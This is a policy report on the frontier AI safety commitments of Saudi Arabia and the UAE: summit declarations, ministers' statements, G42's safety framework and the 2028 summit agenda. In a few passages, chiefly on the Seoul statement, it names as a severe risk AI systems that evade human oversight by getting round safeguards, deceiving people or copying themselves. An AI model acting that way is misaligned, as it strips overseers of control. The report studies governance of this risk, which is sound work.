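The Emirati government could let outside researchers study how often its officials overrule the AI agents it is introducing, and whether those officials can reliably stop one. Few governments will have as much material for such a study. The UAE would gain little by commissioning another general survey, since the UN's scientific panel now publishes one every year.

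A host can also avoid the need for consensus by making agreements with companies. South Korea and Britain used the Seoul summit, which they co-hosted, to announce the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. India instead collected promises from developers about sharing data on AI use and testing models in more languages. France used its summit to attract money, and Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. The largest single part came from the UAE, which had agreed days earlier to finance a data-centre campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion.

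The UAE may have more leverage over developers than any earlier host, because they want its capital, energy and building sites. It could ask a company that hopes to build in Abu Dhabi to accept outside testing of its models. But Abu Dhabi also wants those companies to come, and may not want to annoy them with conditions that a rival location would not impose.

### The agenda the UAE inherits from Geneva

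The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is the Swiss government's delegate for the summit. Her tasks include attracting senior participants and suggesting initiatives for the summit to launch. The ITU's AI for Good conference will run alongside the summit, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

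The word "use" in the second priority is a problem for frontier safety, because use begins when someone puts a system to work and some of the most serious risks arise earlier. Thieves could steal a model before its release, or developers could lose control of one they run only internally. The Paris Call explicitly covers training and internal use. Geneva's agenda could still grow to include them, because OFCOM describes the framework as open enough to accommodate new developments.

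The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, which is modest for a summit of this kind. In 2025 it expected to cover this from existing budgets and outside contributions, without extra public money. It has since promised that sponsors will not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

The UAE could easily spend more, but it would find that promise harder to copy. A Swiss sponsor is usually a private company with one interest in the agenda. Many of the UAE's largest AI investors and developers have ties to the state, so a rule about outside sponsors would not cover the companies with the most to gain. An Emirati version would also need to keep those companies out of the drafting of the declaration.

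Switzerland is as interested in business as the UAE. Rösti told a forum in Bern in September that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). Participants in an early consultation instead wanted the summit to produce practical tools that would stay useful afterwards, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026).

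None of this will bind the UAE, which can drop the Geneva themes as freely as France dropped Britain's. It mainly inherits expectations. Other governments will ask in 2028 what became of any working group on testing or timetable for sharing results agreed in Geneva, but if Geneva produces only a general statement about trust, the UAE can repeat it.

Other meetings may also change the agenda before 2028. Britain wants to take international standards for AI to the 2027 summit of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If the G20 agrees on standards, the UAE would have a text to build on and extend to countries outside the group, but the AI summit could also have less to do.

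### What the UAE has said about 2028

The main Emirati statement on the 2028 summit is still the one WAM published in February 2026, and it is general. Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, spoke of international dialogue and bringing together different perspectives. The stated aims are sustainable growth, knowledge transfer, capacity-building in developing countries, and international frameworks for global challenges. The statement mentions safety in phrases such as "safe AI use", alongside ethics and inclusion, but does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control. Middle East AI News adds that the UAE and Switzerland are committed to "flexible and balanced" governance of technology, a description that would fit almost any policy.

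These aims are close to those of the New Delhi summit, where the UAE made the announcement, so the occasion may have influenced the wording. But they also match the Emirati speeches at the UN and the AI programme for Africa. The evidence so far therefore suggests that the 2028 summit will most likely be about development and the adoption of AI. Abu Dhabi's own AI event in October 2026, though unconnected to the summit series, had a similar focus. It was about using AI in healthcare, energy and public services, according to *AI race enters a new phase* (Rasheed, 2026).

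The UAE's choices in Paris in November 2026 are more recent evidence. It joined a French declaration on protecting children from unsafe AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Call includes Bahrain, a much smaller Gulf monarchy, but not the UAE, which may not have been invited or may sign later. The UAE has plenty of time to change course. Early 2026 was also before the UN panel's first report and the Paris Call, both of which made severe risks harder for a host to ignore.

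### Which choices would show a serious interest in catastrophic risk

The final declaration will be a poor measure of Emirati intentions, because a single powerful government can weaken it. The decisions that the UAE takes alone are better evidence, and some of them will be visible well before the summit opens:

- The published themes could name misuse and loss of control, and the programme could give them a session for heads of government. A panel of academics on the last afternoon would suggest much less interest.
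- The UAE could invite the people who test frontier models, from government institutes and independent groups, along with the developers' chief executives. It would also need American and Chinese officials with authority over AI.
- Its first draft could keep the Paris Call's duties on evaluation, shutdown and incident reporting, and add what that text lacks, such as a shared description of the test results that should stop a release.
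- It could require Emirati AI companies to accept those duties before it asks foreign ones to.
- It could publish a review of what companies and governments have done about their promises from earlier summits.

The review would be the cheapest of these options. The summit series has no secretariat, so nobody has the job of checking past announcements, and each host has a reason to prefer new announcements to an awkward list of old ones. In two years, the UAE could send every signatory the same questions and publish the answers, including any refusals. It could also pay for a small permanent staff to repeat the review and pass the records to the next host. That would give the series some continuity, but other governments would want a say in who employed the staff.

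High attendance, record investment or another call for "safe" AI would prove very little, but a failed attempt at a strong text could count in the UAE's favour. If Emirati officials circulated a draft with firm limits and the United States struck them out, the final declaration would be as weak as if the UAE had never tried. Outsiders could tell the difference only if someone published or leaked the first draft.

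## What have the two governments signed and said about frontier AI safety?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE have both accepted in writing that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and, in 2024, a more specific statement in Seoul that covers chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that evade human oversight. Later summit texts were much less demanding. Of the two countries, only the UAE is on the published list of signatories to the Paris statement of 2025. Both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, which does not contain the word "risk". Their ministers have spoken more about access to AI, or the drawbacks of regulating it too heavily, than about mass harm.

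### Who signed what

| Text | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Wording on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Misuse or loss of control could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | "Severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons and from AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Not on the published list | Yes | None, though it praises the earlier summits' work on safety |
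| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | None |

"Signing" is a loose word for endorsing these texts, which are all voluntary.

The table follows the official lists. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of countries "represented" at the summit, which leaves some doubt about who agreed to the text. However, a UK government press release names both Gulf states among those endorsing it. For the New Delhi declaration, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including both Gulf states, along with the European Union and the UN's fund for agricultural development. Early press reports gave lower totals, with 86 countries in The National and 89 in Enterprise's *New Delhi Declaration*.

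### What the Bletchley Declaration asks for

The governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI by comparison with the best models of the day, so the definition changes as models improve. They also included narrower systems with similarly harmful abilities, which could cover a specialised program for designing proteins. They attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration's strongest sentence, which refers to catastrophic harm, follows from these concerns.

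The commitments are modest compared with the warning. Signatories resolved to keep cooperating on frontier risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, and support an international network of safety research. Each government was also to develop risk-based policies, safety-testing tools and more public-sector expertise, adapted to its own circumstances and laws. The signatories said developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities.

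A government could satisfy most of this by publishing a national policy and attending the next summit. The declaration also says a good deal about digital divides and the UN's development goals, so a minister could talk only about access without contradicting it.

### What the Seoul statement asks for

Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was more precise, describing two ways a model could pose a severe risk. A model could give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorists, who want to make or use chemical or biological weapons. It could also escape human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. Ministers acknowledged the "necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of advanced agents. Misalignment means a system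 pursues something other than what its developers or users intended.

The statement contains four commitments that matter for frontier safety:

- Governments recognised that they have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their countries.
- They recognised a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries, if those models could pose severe risks.
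- They planned to share good practice and test data through AI safety institutes or similar bodies.
- They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

The commitment on frameworks applies to the Gulf states even when the models come from California, because people use them in Riyadh and Dubai. But it covers only models on the market or open to the public, so it would not apply to a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own staff. The commitment on outside evaluations depends on where a company develops its models, so it becomes more demanding as a country's own AI industry grows.

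The Seoul thresholds are the closest either government has come to accepting red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross. They mark the point where safeguards become necessary, so a developer with good enough safeguards could go past them. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* therefore uses too strong a term. Governments also described the proposals as an "ambition", and the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Companies made separate promises at Seoul about setting their own thresholds.

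The statement uses verbs such as "recognise" and "plan", which leave governments wide discretion, but outsiders can check whether a country has a framework for frontier models or a public body able to test them. It is much harder to hold a government to Bletchley's promise to deepen understanding.

Neither Gulf state joined the narrower agreement of the day before. In that text on the science of AI safety, published by the UK government (2024), the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union promised closer coordination. Saudi Arabia and the UAE seem to have been absent because they weren't invited rather than because they refused, but this left them outside a smaller group that was working on the technical side of safety.

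The UAE's own foreign policy on AI, written about four months after the Seoul statement, is better evidence of how lightly it took the Seoul wording. The policy's commitment on harmful AI applies only to nations that intend harm, so it covers neither of the two dangers in the Seoul statement. The UAE could have used the language already agreed in Seoul but did not.

### Saudi Arabia and the Paris list

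The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued on the last day of the Paris summit, names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The list includes the UAE but not Saudi Arabia or any other Gulf monarchy. The English version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names, so Saudi Arabia's absence is unlikely to be a French press office error.

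Saudi Arabia attended the summit but was not among the signatories of its main text, issued on 11 February. Abdullah Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, spoke at a session the day before and said that the kingdom had presented a "pioneering model" for AI governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025).

Saudi Arabia may have signed later. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency said on the day that more countries could still sign. By May the number of signatories had risen to 64 countries and organisations, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025), which names only a few. It is therefore safer to say that the kingdom was not an original signatory than that it refused to sign.

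Britain stayed out because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance, a government spokesperson said, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. There was no comparable explanation for Saudi Arabia's absence, and the possible ones are guesses. Saudi Arabia might have disliked the statement's call for AI based on human rights and its mention of gender equality, but it had accepted language on human rights at Bletchley and Seoul. It might also have preferred not to sign something that the United States had rejected, or officials may not have cleared the text in time.

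Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the 2025 Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Britain and the United States. All but Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in 2026. Saudi Arabia's record on the three texts therefore matches that of the United States and some of its close partners. This is slight evidence that Saudi Arabia followed Washington's lead, but Japan, South Korea and most of NATO signed in Paris even though the United States did not.

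The UAE signed the Paris statement and Saudi Arabia did not, but this difference hardly matters for frontier safety, because signing created no duty about weapons or loss of control. In the statement's one short paragraph on trust and safety, governments commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mostly means misinformation. The statement names no other risk from AI.

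The UAE does not seem to have publicized its signature much either. A report by its state news agency, WAM, which Aletihad published as *61 countries agree on 'open, inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), mentions China, France and India among the signatories but not the UAE.

### How severe risk disappeared from the texts

The New Delhi Declaration's strongest safety wording is in its section "Secure and Trusted AI". There, governments say it remains important to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also cautiously welcome a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country may use.

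The declaration does not require its signatories to do anything. It describes the Commons as "voluntary and non-binding", and the same is true of its other initiatives, on subjects such as reskilling workers and saving energy. The declaration does not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control, and the words "safety" and "harm" do not appear in it.

The wording on severe risk became more precise between Bletchley and Seoul, almost disappeared in Paris, and was gone a year later in New Delhi. Responsibility also shifted towards industry. At Seoul, governments recognised their own role in managing the risks of frontier models, but in New Delhi they recognised the importance of industry's voluntary efforts. The number of countries behind the text rose from 28 at Bletchley to 90 in New Delhi. With that many signatories, including Russia, Iran, Israel and the United States, the text was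 always likely to be mild.

It would be unfair to blame the Gulf states for this, because France and India ran the two later summits and chose what to emphasise. Both Gulf governments had accepted the stronger language when Britain and South Korea proposed it. But since they endorsed first demanding texts and later empty ones, without visible complaint about either, their signatures are weak evidence of what they would write themselves. A text that requires some sacrifice from its signatories would be a better test, and the UAE was not among the first signatories of President Macron's Paris Call.

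### What ministers have said

Omar Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, has made statements that seem at first to contradict each other. In October 2023, three weeks before Bletchley, he told an audience in Dubai that dealing with AI's risks now was critical to prevent a "big catastrophe" (Cabral, 2023, *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*). In late November he warned a business forum in Abu Dhabi about too much regulation, comparing it to the calligraphers who, he said, kept the printing press out of the Middle East for nearly 200 years (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*).

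He would probably say he wants quick rules on particular uses of AI and none on the technology as a whole. In an interview with Al-Monitor (2023), he called it "a non-starter" to regulate everything with the word AI in it, and said governments should not be led by fear or blind optimism. He was bluntest in a public conversation with a CNN presenter, published in the Dubai Future Foundation's *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*, where he said "You cannot govern AI" and proposed governing the use cases instead. He also urged countries to agree on AI governance sooner than they had on climate change, so he was not against international rules as such.

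Two reasonable arguments support this approach. The same language model can help a pupil with homework and a hospital with patient records, and a hospital regulator is better placed to judge the second use than a new authority for all AI. Rules for particular uses also go out of date more slowly, because a hospital's duties to its patients stay much the same when the model changes.

Regulating use cases, as Al Olama prefers, works badly for catastrophic risk because terrorists will not declare how they plan to use a model. Like the Geneva summit's focus on use, it also leaves a gap before release. At Seoul, the UAE endorsed a statement covering the "design, development, deployment and use" of frontier models. Al Olama's approach would leave most of that range unregulated, since the first three stages come before or at release. In Geneva in July 2026, he reportedly still wanted to move the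 discussion away from individual models.

The printing press is also a poor guide here, because the worst that adopting it slowly could do was leave a region backward, and no press could help a small group of people kill many others. It is a good comparison if the main danger is that the region falls behind again, which is clearly what worries him.

His clearest warning about loss of control came in October 2024, when he told a meeting in Dubai that governments had to set boundaries for AI or risk losing control of it (Alomar, 2024, *AI will 'get out of hand' without boundaries, UAE minister warns*). He may have meant that the technology spreads faster than governments can make rules for it, as has also happened with social media. His remark fits that political meaning at least as well as the technical one. The same is true of his 2026 speech to the UN's Global Dialogue, where he spoke of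 avoiding tyranny and of access for "the many" (The National, 2026).

Alghamdi has said less that is memorable, but he spoke more directly about frontier AI safety at the summits. At Bletchley he spoke of the need for collaboration and a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). His wording was close to that of the declaration his government had just endorsed, so it shows agreement with the British agenda but adds nothing to it.

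At Seoul he went a little further. According to the headline of Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024), he favoured law, which few governments at these summits did openly. The Saudi site Bawaba AI gives a softer account of his speech to the ministers, citing proactive measures, strategic cooperation and a commitment to ethical standards. Neither version specifies what the law should require of a frontier developer. Arab News also reported that the Seoul summit had focused partly on preparations for SDAIA's own Global AI Summit that September, but the ministers' statement does not mention the Riyadh summit, so this was at most a subject for Alghamdi's side meetings.

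The two countries have discussed the misuse of AI mainly at the UN, where the Saudi ambassador listed deepfakes and cyberattacks among the risks and the UAE warned of election interference. Comments on biological weapons by ministers from either country are much harder to find, even though both governments signed a text about them.

The Saudi government's strongest theme is unequal access to AI. The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, argued in July 2026 that the concentration of frontier models and data centres in a few countries creates a shared international responsibility, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Saudi Arabia Calls for Global Partnership to Bridge AI Gaps* (2026). He treated frontier AI as something most countries lack. A safety researcher would see an advantage in that concentration, since a handful of developers is easier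 to check than hundreds. Alswaha would presumably answer that it leaves most of the world dependent on decisions made in two countries, which is a reasonable objection. None of the four summit texts includes a way to widen access to the most capable models without also giving more people the means to misuse them.

A statement on catastrophic risk from Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, would carry more weight than one from any of these ministers. He led the Emirati delegation to New Delhi, but The National's report of the summit does not quote him. His best-known contribution to AI diplomacy is the programme for Africa, which also concerns access.

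Neither government seems to have called for a pause in development, a licence for frontier developers or a red line of its own. Al Olama's "boundaries" and Alghamdi's "legal frameworks" could include any of these, or none. The Emirati policy of 2024, with its "checkpoints" inside AI tools, is more concrete, but it refers only to ethical standards. Al Olama's advice at Davos in January 2024 suggests why there is so little detail. GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister* reports that he wanted governments to understand AI before regulating it, said that some players were approaching it with "ignorance", and argued that countries cannot regulate it in isolation. The advice is sensible and supports holding international summits, but he gave it almost three years ago.

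### Their part in the International AI Safety Report

Both governments have had a small role in the International AI Safety Report, the main scientific review of frontier risks. At Seoul, they and the other signatories resolved to support further editions. They can also comment on the report through its expert advisory panel, whose members are nominated by the 30 countries that Britain invited to Bletchley and by the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

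The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, dated July 2025, between the first two full editions, includes nominees from Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Saudi Arabia's nominee is Fahad Albalawi, a senior AI adviser at SDAIA. The UAE's is Noora AlMalek, an associate project manager in Al Olama's federal office for AI, the digital economy and remote work.

Panel members advise the chair on the report's content, and share and promote its findings at home. A government can object to a passage or point out missing evidence, but the chair decides what to do with the advice. Taking part does not commit a government to agree with the findings or act on them.

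Saudi media have overstated this role. Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the kingdom, through SDAIA, helped prepare the report for the second year running, and presents this as proof of its "leading role" in responsible innovation. SDAIA did take part for a second year, but Saudi Arabia's role was to advise the chair rather than draft the report. It had one nominee, like every other country, including Kenya and Chile.

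The seat on the safety report matters more to Saudi Arabia than to the UAE. No Saudi sits on the UN's Scientific Panel, so the report is the kingdom's best way to take part in the international assessment of frontier risks. It also gives the government itself a way to take part, since states nominate the members.

Promoting the findings at home may be the more useful part of the nominees' job. The report discusses at length risks that Gulf ministers tend not to discuss, including biological weapons and loss of control, and both nominees work in the bodies that make their countries' AI policy. AlMalek is particularly well placed to promote the findings because her office reports to the minister who speaks for the UAE on the 2028 summit.

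## Do their AI companies and domestic rules carry out what was signed?

The two countries' AI companies and domestic rules only partly carry out what was signed. Two Emirati organisations, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. G42 published the safety policy it had promised on time, and its text compares well with most others. The Technology Innovation Institute still had none by December 2025. No Saudi company is on the list of signatories, and both governments' domestic guidance deals mainly with everyday uses of AI.

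### What the companies promised, and who signed

The commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, have eight parts. A company assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, and checks how close its models are to them. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds and what it will do if they fail. In the extreme case, it promises not to develop or deploy the model. Signatories agreed to publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025.

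Each company writes its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Government input is a weak outside check in Abu Dhabi, because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the Abu Dhabi government.

Both organisations were among the original 16 signatories. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA. None of the 20 is Saudi. Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN could not have signed at Seoul because it did not exist until May 2025. The last additions to the official list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), date from 7 February 2025. HUMAIN had not joined by June 2026, so the commitments do not cover it.

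When the UK government announced the commitments, it cited Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE to show the agreement's reach. Neither had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish one.

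The institute's silence matters more than that of some others on the list because the institute makes the Falcon models and lets anyone download them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or switch the model off when a problem appears. A developer cannot do either to copies that people have already downloaded, so it controls only the checks made before release.

### What G42's framework covers

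G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares it with eleven others and reproduces long passages. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, also helped G42 write the framework, as did the French non-profit SaferAI.

The framework sets thresholds for two dangerous capabilities. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could help someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology develop a biological weapon, or make it easier to design new weapons that do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. Neither definition contains a number, so someone at G42 would have to judge what counts as critical.

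G42 has no thresholds for loss of control. A summary on its website lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as "potential future additions", and METR found thresholds only for biology and cyberattacks. Yet G42 claimed in a press release, carried by PR Newswire, that it had clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", and it repeated the claim in October 2025. In the press release, G42 seems to have described an intention as if it were already policy.

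G42 leaves large gaps compared with the statement the Emirati government endorsed at Seoul. It covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, and does not cover systems that evade human oversight, though it adds cyberattacks. Meta, a much larger developer, also has no threshold for loss of control.

### How G42 tests a model, and what follows

G42 first tests its models on benchmarks that take little effort to run. If a model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too. Otherwise it runs a deeper evaluation, in which testers use fine-tuning, careful prompting and software tools to draw out everything the model can do. They may also test models built for Arabic or Hindi in those languages, which is sensible because a model can refuse a request in English but answer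 it in another language.

The presumption saves a company behind the frontier a lot of expensive work, and it is reasonable if the two models have similar strengths. It is less safe for specialised models, because a model trained on biological data could do badly on benchmarks written for chatbots and still be good at designing proteins. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the frontier, does not apply its lighter rules to models specially trained on chemical or biological data. G42 accepts that biological design tools need their own measures, but it had not yet developed them when it wrote its framework.

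What a model can do determines which safeguards it needs. There are four levels for deployment, meaning protection against misuse by customers, and four for security, meaning protection against theft:

- Level 1 is for models with minimal dangerous abilities. They need nothing new on account of catastrophic risk, and G42 may release them openly.
- At level 2, a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably, and a criminal or terrorist group should be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
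- At level 3, deployment safeguards should withstand sophisticated attempts at misuse, and security should withstand thieves with the support of a state.
- At level 4, deployment safeguards should also withstand attackers with state support. The security standard is worded almost exactly like level 3, so it is hard to tell what the extra level adds.

G42 must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the necessary security level, and it must restrict the model's release if it cannot reach the deployment level. That wording is firmer than many companies use, but it still allows a restricted release, whereas the signatories at Seoul promised not to deploy at all in extreme cases.

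Four G42 executives, including the general counsel, sit on the governance board that oversees all this. The framework also provides for an annual external review.

### How the framework compares with others

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third with 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of Google DeepMind at 20%.

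| Area | G42 | Median of 12 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 17% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| Governance | 38% | 20% | 49% |
| Overall | 24% | 18% | 34% |

Most of G42's lead comes from governance. It scored 90% for having a management risk committee, where no other company got more than 25%, and 90% for involving outside auditors, but zero for oversight by its board of directors. On the technical side it is close to the median. It got 25% for its pause policy, half the best score, and 2% for assurance, which means positive evidence that a model is safe when other safeguards are not enough.

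SaferAI graded a text it had helped write. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but the ranking is still less independent than it looks, because a company that takes SaferAI's advice will tend to do well on SaferAI's criteria. They also did not check whether companies follow their frameworks. METR, which gives no scores, found all nine elements it looked for in only six of the twelve policies, including G42's, but METR had also contributed to G42's policy.

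The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a better-known ranking, the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The December 2025 edition graded eight developers, none of them from the Gulf.

### What G42 has done since

The first real evidence of practice is G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in October 2025. In a February press release, G42 had promised a report with "key safety insights and risk assessments". The report describes the company's committees, policies and review steps at length, but it includes no results from biological or cyber tests and no example of a model that G42 delayed or held back. Perhaps none of its models has come close enough to a threshold to require that. A table of benchmark scores would have shown whether any had, with little extra effort.

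Parts of the company's governance system were still new. Eight months after the framework came out, the external governance audits were still described as something to come. The Executive Council, the company's highest body for responsible AI, had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much. Staff training was further along, and 92% of full-time employees had taken a course on AI risks, ethics and the EU's AI Act.

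On paper, the review process could stop a dangerous project. Teams assess risks before development and again before launch, and a special committee reviews frontier models and sensitive uses. If the committee finds the risk too high and the team cannot reduce it, the project ends. However, business leaders can apply for temporary exceptions to the company's responsible AI policy, and the Executive Council gets its authority from the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind for a similar weakness, because it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without senior executives' agreement.

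The evaluations that G42 describes in most detail concern ordinary quality and harm. One of its companies, M42, built tests for medical language models that cover clinical safety and bias. Another benchmark grades Arabic models on qualities such as correctness, honesty and harmlessness. These tests are useful, particularly in Arabic, where developers have fewer to choose from, but they would not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

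G42's X-Risks Leaderboard is an open platform that measures the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to Fast Company Middle East, which drew on the company's own announcement. The leaderboard covers chemistry, which G42's framework leaves out. G42 could use it to publish dangerous-capability scores with each new model it releases.

### Domestic rules and safety institutes

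California and the EU now have rules for frontier models that differ considerably from rules for ordinary AI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The EU supports its AI Act with a code of practice, whose signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable.

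The main Saudi and Emirati texts on AI are non-binding guidance. Saudi Arabia's include SDAIA's ethics principles and deepfake guidelines. The UAE has AI ethics principles and guidelines, which emphasise fairness, accountability, transparency, robustness and security, and a 2024 charter with twelve general principles. Both countries also have data protection laws, which do bind companies. These laws can stop a hospital from handing over patient records to train a model, but they don't cover whether the finished model could help design a weapon.

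G42's own account suggests that foreign rules may affect it as much as Emirati ones. The company aligns itself with the UAE's ethics guidelines and recognises the oversight of the country's AI ministry. But it also sorts its systems into risk classes, much as the EU's AI Act does, and models its procedures on an American risk-management standard. A company that wants customers in Europe and the United States has good commercial reasons to do so.

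Neither Saudi Arabia nor the United Arab Emirates was among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, although both had planned at the Seoul summit to work through such institutes "or similar bodies". Kenya was a founding member, so a country did not need a frontier AI developer to join.

Abu Dhabi has a possible candidate for the "similar body". G42, Microsoft and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence have set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which is meant to become one of the largest research institutes in its field. G42 says it is also meant to be independent of its founders. If the foundation hired people who can test models for dangerous abilities, it could do much of a safety institute's technical work. But it would still lack a government's authority to ask a company for access, and its stated interests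 are industry practice and a larger role for the Global South.

### Does it matter that neither state trains the most capable models?

An Emirati or Saudi official could reply that most of this is premature, because the Seoul commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. By that definition, the Technology Innovation Institute may never have built a model it had to test. But the definition does not excuse the institute from publishing a framework, because that promise had a fixed date. METR lists G42 and Magic among companies that wrote policies before they had trained and deployed a frontier model.

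A deeper flaw in the definition is that the frontier moves. A developer that stays two years behind will never have a frontier model in the Seoul sense, but its models will keep gaining dangerous abilities. METR cites OpenAI's finding that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were close to helping novices create known biological threats. G42 set its own biological threshold at roughly that level. OpenAI released the system in early 2025, so a company that matches it today and lets anyone download the result could create a serious risk while remaining well behind the leaders. METR's template avoids the problem by measuring models against the frontier at a fixed date, such as early 2024.

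The stronger version of the reply is that the Gulf states' main responsibility lies in hosting computing for others. G42 and HUMAIN are building large data centres for foreign customers, under conditions that the US government attaches to the export of advanced chips. If a leading American developer runs its best model in Abu Dhabi, thieves who break into the site could steal something far more dangerous than any Falcon model. The reply seems right about where the greater danger lies, but the Seoul commitments are addressed to organisations that develop and deploy models, and they contain no duties for hosting other companies' models.

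Some duties reach the host anyway, through its customers. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed, the company must document how models that need its stricter safeguards will meet the standard even in a partner's facilities. A host that wants such a customer has to build to its specification. But a developer with no policy of its own would make no such demands, and a data-centre operator usually can't tell what a tenant's model can do.

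The operator can still decide who rents its computing power. G42 already asks suppliers more than 40 questions before it buys an AI system, and it attaches conditions to some of the models it passes on. It could also attach conditions to computing power, for instance by leasing large clusters only to developers that have published a safety framework and agreed to report serious incidents. HUMAIN could adopt the same terms even though it signed nothing at Seoul. Each company would worry about losing customers to the other, so the terms would be easier to introduce if both adopted them together.

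## How directly do Riyadh and Abu Dhabi compete as hosts?

Saudi Arabia and the UAE compete directly for investors, technology companies and prestige. They compete much less over AI governance, because they have built their positions in different organisations. The war of 2026 hurt both as hosts, though at different times of the year, and neither seems to have taken over the events the other lost.

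### Evidence for a rivalry

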